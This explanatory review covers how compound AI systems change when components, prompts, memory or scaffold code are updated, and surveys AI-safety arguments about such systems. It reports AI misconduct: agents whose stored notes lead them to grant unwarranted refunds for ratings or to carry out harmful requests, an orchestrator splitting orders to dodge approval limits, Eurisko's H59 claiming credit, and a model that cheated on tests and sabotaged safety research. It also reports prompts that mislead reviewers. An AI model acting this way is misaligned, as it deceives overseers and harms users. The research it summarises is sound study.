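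The weak point is the assumption that failures are nearly independent. If heavy rain affects every sensor, so that the second component fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the factor rises from 1.1 to 100,000. An update can also change the factor without raising either component's own failure rate, as happened with the camera and the radar. The 16 million examples would reveal this only if they included enough joint failures, and they would almost certainly include none.

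More recent theory supports intermediate supervision in some cases and end-to-end training in others. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyses a learner that applies the same rule repeatedly, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. If the training data show every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps, for any class of rules with limited flexibility. If the data show only the final answer, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps. But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case that favours end-to-end training. All the candidate rules give the same answer after two steps, so a learner needs no examples to get the answer right, while learning the single step can take arbitrarily many. Intermediate supervision would use all of that data to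 learn details that don't affect the answer.

### Where automated driving stands

Self-driving companies have moved towards end-to-end training since 2016 but still disagree about how far to go. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began with many specialized models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that design as "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models.

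Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid between a modular system and a single network. Its components pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, and gradients can flow through the whole model. The model also produces named outputs, including objects, their attributes and a map of the road, which Waymo uses to check the car's plans, run simulations and provide feedback for training. A separate validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it.

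This design keeps some of the benefits of a pipeline without forcing all information through categories that people chose. But the planner also receives the embeddings, so a correct list of objects doesn't prove that the planner relied on it. The unlabelled outputs in concept bottleneck models cause the same problem.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its driving record can't confirm the claim, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in using lidar, radar and detailed maps. The two designs may also differ less than the public argument suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the whole industry is moving towards end-to-end designs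 based on transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

### When a new model breaks an old system

In language-model systems, the most common component upgrade is a new model from the provider. The prompts, tools and other models around it were usually tuned for the old one.

Tursio, a company that sells a search tool for business databases, measured the effect on its own product, which makes an average of 33 model calls per query. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every regression test with GPT-4-32k, the model its engineers had written them for. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the old model had inferred, such as sorting results by date when a user asked about a trend. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes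 added messages that the next program couldn't read.

The drops are small, but failed tests block a software release, and the provider was about to withdraw the old model. Rewriting the prompts with explicit rules brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. The upgrade was therefore not self-defeating by Wu and colleagues' definition, because adapting the rest of the system removed the harm.

The drop can be much larger when the upgraded component is a judge. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive models the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query. They then measured how often the grade exactly matched a human's. These are results on one of their two datasets:

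| Change of model | Simple grading prompt | Prompt with a list of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |

The same upgrade could help with one prompt and hurt with the other, so a developer can't predict the effect from the model alone. Even upgrades that raised the average got some judgements wrong that the older model had got right. If a judge like this supplies the reward for training, upgrading it changes what the policy learns, even if nobody edits the judge's instructions.

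Partner models can depend on one another in the same way. *TeamTR* (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to work as a team, then replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model. The team's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, immediately fell by 18% and recovered only gradually with further training. Adapting the new model to 500 sample situations before it joined the team largely prevented the drop.

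A scaffold built for an older model can also hold back a newer one. *JoMoHa* (2026), which alternates between training a model and its scaffold, describes a household task that a later version of the model completed in 14 turns without the learned scaffold. With an older version of the scaffold, which failed to keep track of what had already happened, the same model hit the 50-turn limit before finishing. This is a single case, but a developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described the same pattern, in which mechanisms that made up for an old model's weaknesses constrained its successor.

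*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) offers a way to tell a bad change from one that the model hasn't yet adapted to:

*return = ceiling − mismatch*

The ceiling is the best result that any model could achieve through a given interface, and the mismatch is how far the actual model falls short of it. Suppose an interface has a ceiling of 80 and the model's mismatch is 20, for a return of 60. A new interface that lets the model send several clicks at once raises the ceiling to 82 but the mismatch to 40, so the return falls to 42. If training then reduces the mismatch to 15, the return rises to 67. Developers who tested only with a frozen model would have rejected the new interface, even though it gives a higher return after training. In the paper's own experiment with batched clicks, the mismatch likewise rose about ten times as much as the ceiling, and the return was higher than with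 the original interface once the model had adapted.

Many component upgrades don't make the whole system worse. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), researchers developed their agents' prompts and tools for GPT-4.1, but the agents still improved substantially with newer models, including GPT-5. The researchers expected retuning to improve them further.

### What pipeline training buys and what it costs

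With pipeline training, developers know what each component was trained to do, which makes failures easier to trace. Wu and colleagues could explain the pedestrian results because they could break down the depth model's own error score by distance and restrict the detector's own training data. In a jointly trained system, the numbers passed between the two might no longer be depths, in which case comparing them with measured distances would reveal little.

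This knowledge has limits. A component's output can carry more information than its objective requires, as happened with the handwritten digits in the concept experiments. The objective may also be poor, as it was when AgentFlow's planner was trained only to imitate GPT-4o.

The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the intermediate objectives, often pay for labels, and accept the loss of any information those objectives leave out. Every update to a model can also affect the models downstream, and Wu and colleagues point out that a single model in a large system can have hundreds or even thousands of downstream models.

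## What changes when prompts, memory and scaffold code are optimized instead of weights?

Developers can optimize a compound AI system by changing its prompts, memory or scaffold while leaving every model's weights fixed. On one benchmark cited in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), changing only the scaffold around a fixed model made a sixfold difference to performance.

Most of these methods work by selection. *HarnessFlow* (2026) lists versions that search over prompts, the connections between agents, and the scaffold's code. These versions store what they learn in different places, which affects whether a person can read or undo it.

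### Prompts

DSPy is a framework in which developers write a system as a series of language model calls and leave the wording of the prompts to an optimizer. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) points out that the program around the prompts stays fixed. One DSPy optimizer, MIPROv2, searches for good instructions and for worked examples to include with them.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes an optimizer that changes only the instructions in a system. GEPA keeps a pool of versions of the system, starting with only the original. In each round, it picks a version and one of its components, then runs that version on a few training questions. It records what the component read and wrote, along with any feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this record and rewrites the component's instructions. If the new version scores higher on the same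 questions, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a separate validation set. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

GEPA sometimes builds on a version with a lower average score. Suppose version A answers the first six of eight validation questions correctly and version B answers only the last two. GEPA picks A three times in four and B one time in four, because B is the best on two questions and may contain a lesson that A lacks.

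One of the prompts that GEPA optimized is used to write the second search query in a system for HotpotQA. The original prompt named only the inputs and the output. The optimized prompt fills most of a page and includes an instruction to search for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

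These are average scores on six benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the weights | 48.9 | |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used about 3,900 runs per benchmark on average with Qwen3 8B, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. One likely reason is that GEPA's language model can use information about why a run failed, while reinforcement learning uses only a numerical score. Reinforcement learning still did better on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. GEPA's gains also vary between studies. *SoftSkill* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA with its own method on a smaller model. GEPA raised scores by 0.5 points on questions with search results and 6.4 points on mathematics, but lowered them by 1.8 points on questions about document images.

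### Notes and memory

An agent can also improve by keeping notes on its past work. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe how this usually works. After each task, the system condenses the agent's actions and the feedback on them into a short note and stores it. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most relevant notes (three, in their experiments) and puts them in the prompt:

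*output = model(task + retrieved notes)*

The model's input now depends on everything the agent has done before. Some systems fill the memory once and then freeze it, while others keep adding to it during use.

This basic procedure scores the attempt but doesn't test whether the note improves later attempts. *MemSkill* (2026) adds such a test for the routines that control what an agent remembers. It saves a copy of the routines after each round of changes and restores the best version so far if the latest one performs worse.

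Lee and colleagues measured how much notes can help a frozen model. They gave it labelled examples one at a time, let it update its memory, and tested it on new cases from law, medicine and chemistry. The model was right 27.4% of the time with no examples and 40.9% of the time with ACE, a method that builds up a long set of notes. Putting all the examples straight into the prompt reached 40.8% with a quarter as much text, so on these tasks the notes were no better than the examples they came from.

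### Scaffold code

Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness searches over scaffolds, the code that decides what a model sees. A coding agent, Claude Code, looks through a folder of the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold to find the causes of failures, then writes new scaffolds, each a single Python file. The program checks that each one runs, scores it on a set of search tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds. The program then keeps those with the best accuracy for the amount of text they use and tests them on tasks that the coding agent has never seen.

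On the law, medicine and chemistry tasks, the best scaffold scored 48.6%, 7.7 points above ACE, while using less than a quarter as much text. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, and the chemistry score was 2 points lower than ACE's. The search's best score was 56.7% when the coding agent could read the logs as well as the code and scores, but only 41.3% without the logs.

In Meta-Harness, one agent improves the scaffold of another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents edit their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

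It starts with one simple agent, a frozen model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on more. It then adds the agent to the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. This allows recovery from a bad step, and two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

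After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included a more precise editing tool and a step that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. They also helped models that the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample, and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

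Several successors change how this search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search with a measure based on whole family lines of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent edits its scaffold while working on a task. *Self-Harness* (2026) groups an agent's failures into patterns and has the same model propose small edits to fix them.

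In the DGM, the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change was fixed and specific to coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. The system improved from 0 to 0.71 at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper, and from 0.06 to 0.37 at designing rewards for a simulated robot. But the first agent scored 0 on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. A version of the DGM adapted to these tasks by hand reached 0.59 and 0.35, and the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest evidence for the new design is that its improvement procedure also worked on a new subject, grading mathematics solutions, where the original procedure achieved almost nothing.

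Even here, the main experiments kept scoring and parent selection outside the code that agents could edit. Lenat similarly protected Eurisko's credit records after one of its rules, H59, began assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

### Can people read the result?

A person can read a prompt, a note or a Python file and may still fail to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse to find instructions that lowered a model's score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request for an answer in a certain format. It cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of an answer. A reviewer would probably have considered the prompt odd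 but harmless.

Length is another obstacle. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, note that the scaffold accounts for most of the code and operational complexity in agents built for long tasks. The evidence for why a change helped can be far longer than the change. Testing one scaffold in Meta-Harness can produce 10 million tokens of logs, which would take a person roughly 500 hours to read. In the most demanding search, the coding agent typically opened 82 files before proposing its next change. Reviewers can read the final scaffold in full, but they have to rely mainly on the coding agent's account of the reasons behind it.

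#### Prompts without words

A continuous prompt is a series of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model processes in place of words. Gradient training adjusts these numbers directly while the model's weights stay fixed, so the embeddings need not correspond to any words.

Tao and colleagues convert written instructions into embeddings and train those. Their most detailed experiment used 294 decisions from a stronger model's successful attempts at ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They then tested a frozen 4-billion-parameter model on 134 new tasks with different versions of the prompt.

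| Prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the written instructions | 44 |
| Moved halfway towards the trained version | 87 |
| Fully trained | 91 |
| Moved the same distance in a random direction | 49 |
| Trained, then replaced by the nearest words | 44 |

Training more than doubled the number of tasks solved, yet each of the 2,806 embeddings was still closest to the word it had started from, so translating the trained prompt back into words would give the original instructions. When Tao and colleagues replaced the embeddings with those words, the model solved exactly the tasks it had solved before training. The gain therefore depended on the embeddings' small shifts away from their original words, and the random control shows that the direction of those shifts mattered. They tested only one trained prompt and one random direction, so the result may not hold for every task.

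Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, had already shown that the nearest words can be actively misleading. They trained continuous prompts for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, and added a second term to the loss:

*total loss = task loss + γ × distance from a chosen text*

The chosen texts were instructions for other tasks or random sentences. With a small weight γ, the prompts came to read almost exactly like the chosen text, with at least 94% word overlap on four of the five datasets, and accuracy on the real task fell by 2% or less. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. A continuous prompt can thus read as instructions for one task while making the model do another. The experiments used very old models, from the GPT-2 family, but the effect was stronger in the larger ones.

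Khashabi and colleagues set out to make their prompts misleading, whereas the trained prompt in the ALFWorld experiment obscured its gain without anyone intending it. Tao and colleagues suggest keeping the written instructions for reference, but warn against treating them as a full explanation of what the trained version does.

### When self-improvement makes an agent less safe

An agent that improves at its task can get worse in other ways. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in agents that change their own memory, tools or workflow, and in models that train themselves.

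#### Memory

In one test of memory, Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, then gave it requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its prompt. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved acceptably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After this single event, the agent's behavior changed. By round 60 its notes linked refunds to good ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses had jumped. In 40 further cases, the researchers wrote the notes about past experiences themselves. More than 60% of the time, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose what had earned good ratings over what the user needed. They never did so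 without the notes. Because the researchers designed these notes to mislead, the rate doesn't show how often an agent would acquire such notes in normal use.

Zhao and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. Their agents took notes only on harmless tasks and then faced harmful ones. To check whether a longer prompt was enough to cause the change, they replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful web browsing tasks that the agents carried out:

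| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes caused nearly all of the increase. Each note was harmless, but they all described how to get something done, never when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe. Hahm and colleagues found much the same when they trained models on successful demonstrations, so agents can develop a habit of acting instead of refusing whether or not their weights change.

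As in that study, part of the increase in unsafe behavior reflects greater ability. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases that had become unsafe and found that in some of them the notes had only helped the agent format its output correctly. These made up as much as 17% of the browsing cases, depending on the model, and 18% to 39% of the cases in a household simulation. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

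#### Tools and workflow

To test the tools that agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one for unpacking archive files. The second made careless use of that tool dangerous, for example with an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of these cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Some of this risk would exist without self-improvement, since an agent that writes new code for every task can also write flawed code, but a flaw in a stored tool recurs each time the agent uses it.

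The workflow result is the clearest case of a system changing around a frozen model. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches over workflows written as code, to improve a system's score on ordinary programming problems. The system began as a single model call, and after 20 rounds the best workflow made three separate attempts, then used another step to choose among them. The system's refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its rate of harmful completions rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

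Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it refuses on all three only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A selection step that always chose an answer over a refusal would then give a refusal rate close to the one measured. Attempts at the same request are not independent, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again, so the selection step may not be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also found that this step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request could be the most harmful one. Nothing in the workflow looks dangerous to a reader, and the DGM's improvements also included making several attempts and keeping the best.

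#### Linking a failure to an earlier change

Comparing an agent before and after a series of changes doesn't show which change caused a failure. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 48 task sequences for a simulated personal assistant. One copy of the agent updates its instructions, memory or tools during the first tasks, while a second copy never changes. Both then face the same safety tests with updates switched off. In one example, an assistant learns from feedback to give fuller answers, and later discloses access details that the recipient didn't need.

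All three models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna, showed failures that a judge traced to an earlier update and that the unchanged copy avoided. The updated agents still completed more tasks in all but one comparison. The benchmark searches for sequences in which the updated agent fails and the unchanged one doesn't, so its results show that such failures happen with ordinary requests but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

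An agent can also lose skills as it improves itself. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that new memories can displace older ones that are still useful. The average loss was only 2.3%, and protecting memories with a good track record reduced it to 0.7%.

### Is optimizing text safer than optimizing weights?

Some researchers argue that agents with goals written in text are safer than agents that acquire goals in training. A more modest claim is that changes to text are easier to find and undo than changes to weights.

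Developers who keep copies can restore old weights as easily as an old prompt. Text has the advantage that they can also remove one lesson and keep the others, for example by deleting only the note about refunds. Nobody can reliably delete a single lesson from a model's weights. Deleting all the notes returns the agent to its original behaviour, but also removes everything useful it has learned.

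Partial repairs have been less successful for both. Telling the coding agent to treat its strategies as reference material, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. When Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had trained itself, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

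Undoing a change also depends on noticing the problem. MemSkill goes back to an earlier version when performance drops, but AFlow's workflow scored better on its task while becoming less safe, so a similar rule would have kept it. And restoring a file doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, such as paying refunds.

Changes to text are easier to confine to one role than changes to weights. Training a model's weights for one role can change its behavior in every other role, whereas a new prompt for the planner leaves the judge's prompt and weights unchanged. Memory weakens this advantage, because the system may retrieve a note in a situation quite unlike the one that produced it. Text can also be reused with a different model. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points, but reusing text could also carry an unwanted habit into a new model.

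Inspection helps most when the harmful part is visible in one place. A reviewer might well question a note that recommends refunds as a way to earn high ratings, but the notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments would pass the same review because the harm came from their combined effect on the model. Monitoring the agent's reasoning as it works may catch some of these cases, and Das and colleagues report that doing so reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Continuous prompts lose most of the benefit of inspection, so the claim that text is safer doesn't apply to them, even though they also leave the weights frozen.

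The most serious weakness is that safety tests can miss these changes. Testing the coding agent's model alone would show a refusal rate of 99.4% both before and after the agent collected its strategies. Testing only the model in AFlow's workflow would also show no change. A company that retrains a model has an obvious reason to test it again, but it may not think of an edited prompt or a new note as creating a new system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) now includes misevolution through memory and tools among the risks it tests. But when an agent adds notes after every task, a test result applies only to the agent as it was that day. In the customer service simulation, a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but the result would have been out of date by round 60.

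## Can a system be misaligned when each component looks safe?

A safety test can also miss a fault because no single component has it. Suppose a company lets a purchasing component spend up to £1,000 per order without a manager's approval. An orchestrator rewarded for speed learns to split a £9,000 order into ten orders of £900. The purchasing component never breaks its limit, and each instruction it receives describes an ordinary purchase. But the £9,000 purchase goes through without the manager's review that the company wanted for large orders.

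Writers on AI safety disagree about how serious such problems could become. Some expect a system built from limited parts to be safer than a single powerful agent, while others expect the parts to eventually work against each other or against their designers. Most of these arguments predate AgentFlow and similar systems, which now provide some evidence about the premises.

### Bounded services

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could consist of many services, such as translation, vehicle guidance and engineering design, rather than one agent with its own goals. Together, these services would cover every task people want done, including developing new services. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

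Drexler's case for safety has three main parts. The first is that strong optimization can limit a system as well as empower it. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that doesn't make it faster. Similarly, if training penalizes side effects and the use of computing resources, it should remove any ability to plan routes from a translation service.

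The second part is that a collection of services doesn't automatically form one agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one, and services can compete or criticize each other's proposals. Drexler adds that services that are fixed functions can't collude, because they can't negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes. The third part is that developers can test each component separately and reuse the ones that work.

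Today's systems don't fit the first part well. AgentFlow's main components all started from the same general-purpose model, so each can do much of the others' work. Their prompts and the scaffold, rather than a lack of other abilities, keep them to their tasks. Drexler's argument also requires a penalty for side effects, and AgentFlow's outcome reward doesn't include one.

A trained planner can adapt to a frozen judge, as in the earlier example with two tools, although two frozen components can't adapt to each other. The point about collusion is correct but leaves out this simpler danger.

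In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler warns that coupled services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and that there is no bright line between agents and other systems. He expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, but thought researchers would be used to them by the time the services became very powerful. The properties of the components can't show whether he was right, because his forecast is about how engineers will cope.

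### Goals in readable text

A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that this makes these agents much easier to align than agents trained entirely by reinforcement learning.

In one example, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can be told to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and its language model can distinguish that from flipping the brick. In another experiment, agents learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, then kept collecting keys even where they had more than they needed. A language agent can be told that keys are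 useful only for opening chests. People can also read a language agent's goals and plans, and stop it if they find something dangerous.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the possible benefit with an estimate by Joe Carlsmith. Assuming that human-level AI is built, Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of four steps: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, some systems encounter inputs that lead them to seek power, their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, and the result is an existential catastrophe.

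*Carlsmith: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%*

*Large reductions: 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%*

*Smaller reductions: 0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 1.9%*

The second line divides the first and third probabilities by ten and halves the second. The third line halves the first and third and cuts the second by a quarter. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the final figure depends mostly on the size of the reduction assumed at each step.

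One objection is that the language model might have goals that the stored sentences don't mention. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, that the model could pursue a long-term plan only by writing the plan into a memory that people can read, and that nobody tells the model its outputs drive an agent.

All three premises are weaker for the systems that developers now train. An orchestrator must know which components it can call, so its prompt usually reveals that it is directing a larger system. AgentFlow's weights stay fixed once training ends, but Li and colleagues trained the planner inside the running system. The planner's behaviour therefore depends on what earned a reward as well as on the goal in its prompt, which brings back the problem with the Lego brick. A readable memory can also have effects that a reader wouldn't predict,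 as when notes from harmless tasks made agents more willing to do harmful ones.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly anticipated this, noting that developers would have a reason to invest in reinforcement learning if it produced better agents. They suggested confining it to narrow skills within a language agent. AgentFlow does nearly the opposite by applying reinforcement learning to the component that plans.

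The paper also suggests having a trusted model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for danger before the agent acts. That could work well as long as nobody trains the planner on the grades, since it could then learn to write plans that only look safe. A commenter on the forum version asked whether the approach would be too slow to compete, and why the paper said so little about attacks on the underlying model.

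The argument also covers only catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AI system. Kirk-Giannini makes this point in reply to Yum, who objects that making AI easier to align could make it easier for malicious people to use.

### Why tools might become agents

The commenter's question about competition is central to an older debate. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy and AI, had proposed building advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition would push developers away from such tools.

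Part of the argument is that the faster a model gets, the greater the speedup a company gets from dropping the human check. Suppose a model takes a minute to reach a decision and a person takes another minute to approve it. Making the model 100 times faster cuts the total only from 120 seconds to 60.6. Removing the person as well cuts it to 0.6 seconds.

The other part is that agents can be more capable, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to use. These choices can improve even their predictions. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and work as a tool instead. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, but a hospital or a bank might accept slower results to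 get predictable ones. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

Developers have since built many agents, including the 30 documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. This fits Gwern's forecast but doesn't show which of the two reasons mattered more.

Gwern observes that a tool's effects depend on what happens to its output. Google Maps only suggests routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Similarly, a language model that only writes text becomes part of an agent when a scaffold turns that text into purchases or emails. Each component can fit Karnofsky's description of a tool even if the whole system doesn't.

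### Components with objectives of their own

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping a system's parts from working against each other. In its simplest example, one part of an agent forms beliefs about the world, and another part acts to make those beliefs as favourable as possible. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the other part than to improve the world.

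They acknowledge that real subsystems are seldom separate agents with their own goals. But the example supports a more general requirement they call robustness to relative scale, which means that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. AgentFlow could fail this requirement because its planner improves during training while its verifier stays frozen. A check that was adequate at the start may be too weak by the end.

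Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why a designer might end up with conflicting parts. The first is that large tasks need subgoals. A system that builds houses may need a component that designs stairs, but that component should optimize stairs only as parts of houses. The second is that a component often can't work with the whole goal, so it uses a simpler stand-in, such as an estimated score, which may diverge from the real goal. The third is that a search through enough possible programs or networks may find one that does well because it pursues its own objective.

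*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Most trained networks needn't be mesa-optimizers. For example, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier itself doesn't search for ways to achieve anything. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training, and making the two agree is the problem of inner alignment.

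The argument therefore requires training to produce a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective. It also requires that objective to match the intended one closely enough to score highly in training, but not closely enough to work as intended in use. A planner seems more likely than an image classifier to meet the first requirement, since it is built to plan. But training could instead give the planner a set of useful heuristics with no single objective behind them.

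Many observed faults, such as H59's manipulation of Eurisko's credit records, can arise without a mesa-optimizer. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tests is closer to the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues, because it later reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research, but this doesn't show that it was pursuing one consistent objective.

A mesa-optimizer also differs from the purchasing example because it would be an unsafe component that looks safe. A better test of that component might reveal it, but no test of the purchasing component alone could reveal the split orders.

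### Learning in one direction

Training changes most prediction systems' predictions to fit the world, much as people correct a map that doesn't match the territory. Changing the world to fit the predictions would also reduce the error. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski asks why training doesn't usually lead systems to do this.

Suppose a model answers two questions in turn. A slightly worse answer to the first would add 0.1 to its error but make the second question easier, reducing its error there by 1. This manipulation would lower the total error, but ordinary training handles each question separately. On the first question, it discourages the worse answer. On the second, it reinforces whatever produced the good answer, which may be parts of the network that did nothing to make the question easier. Demski compares these parts to parasites, and they prevent the manipulation from being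 reinforced enough to survive.

The loss can be written as *L(w, w′)*, where *w* is the weights as they affect the current prediction and *w′* is the same weights as they affected the data through earlier predictions. Training follows the gradient with respect to *w* and treats *w′* as fixed. Demski calls the result partial agency because the learner uses only some of the ways it could reduce its loss.

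Several things can remove this restriction. Reinforcement learning often does so by design, by giving earlier actions credit for later rewards. A mesa-optimizer could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term objectives. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that a model might cheat on a single question by altering the stored answer used to check its output, and Demski agreed that short-sightedness alone doesn't rule this out. The post calls its ideas "very rough intuitions" and leaves open whether the argument can be made precise.

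*The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), also by Demski, applies the same idea to systems that act. A learner can correct a wrong prediction by seeing what happened, but a reward doesn't reveal which action produced it or what rewards the alternatives would have produced. Demski therefore conjectured that learning to act requires two levels: a predictor trained only for accuracy, and an actor that learns from the predictor's estimates. The predictor needs protection from the actor, which might otherwise learn to raise the estimates instead of the rewards.

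The post itself gives evolution as a counterexample, since it improves behaviour without a separate predictor because reproductive success acts directly on each organism. In the comments, Demski also accepted that REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, can learn without one. So the two levels aren't always necessary, but the warning still applies to any system in which a trained component can influence the judge or verifier that evaluates it.

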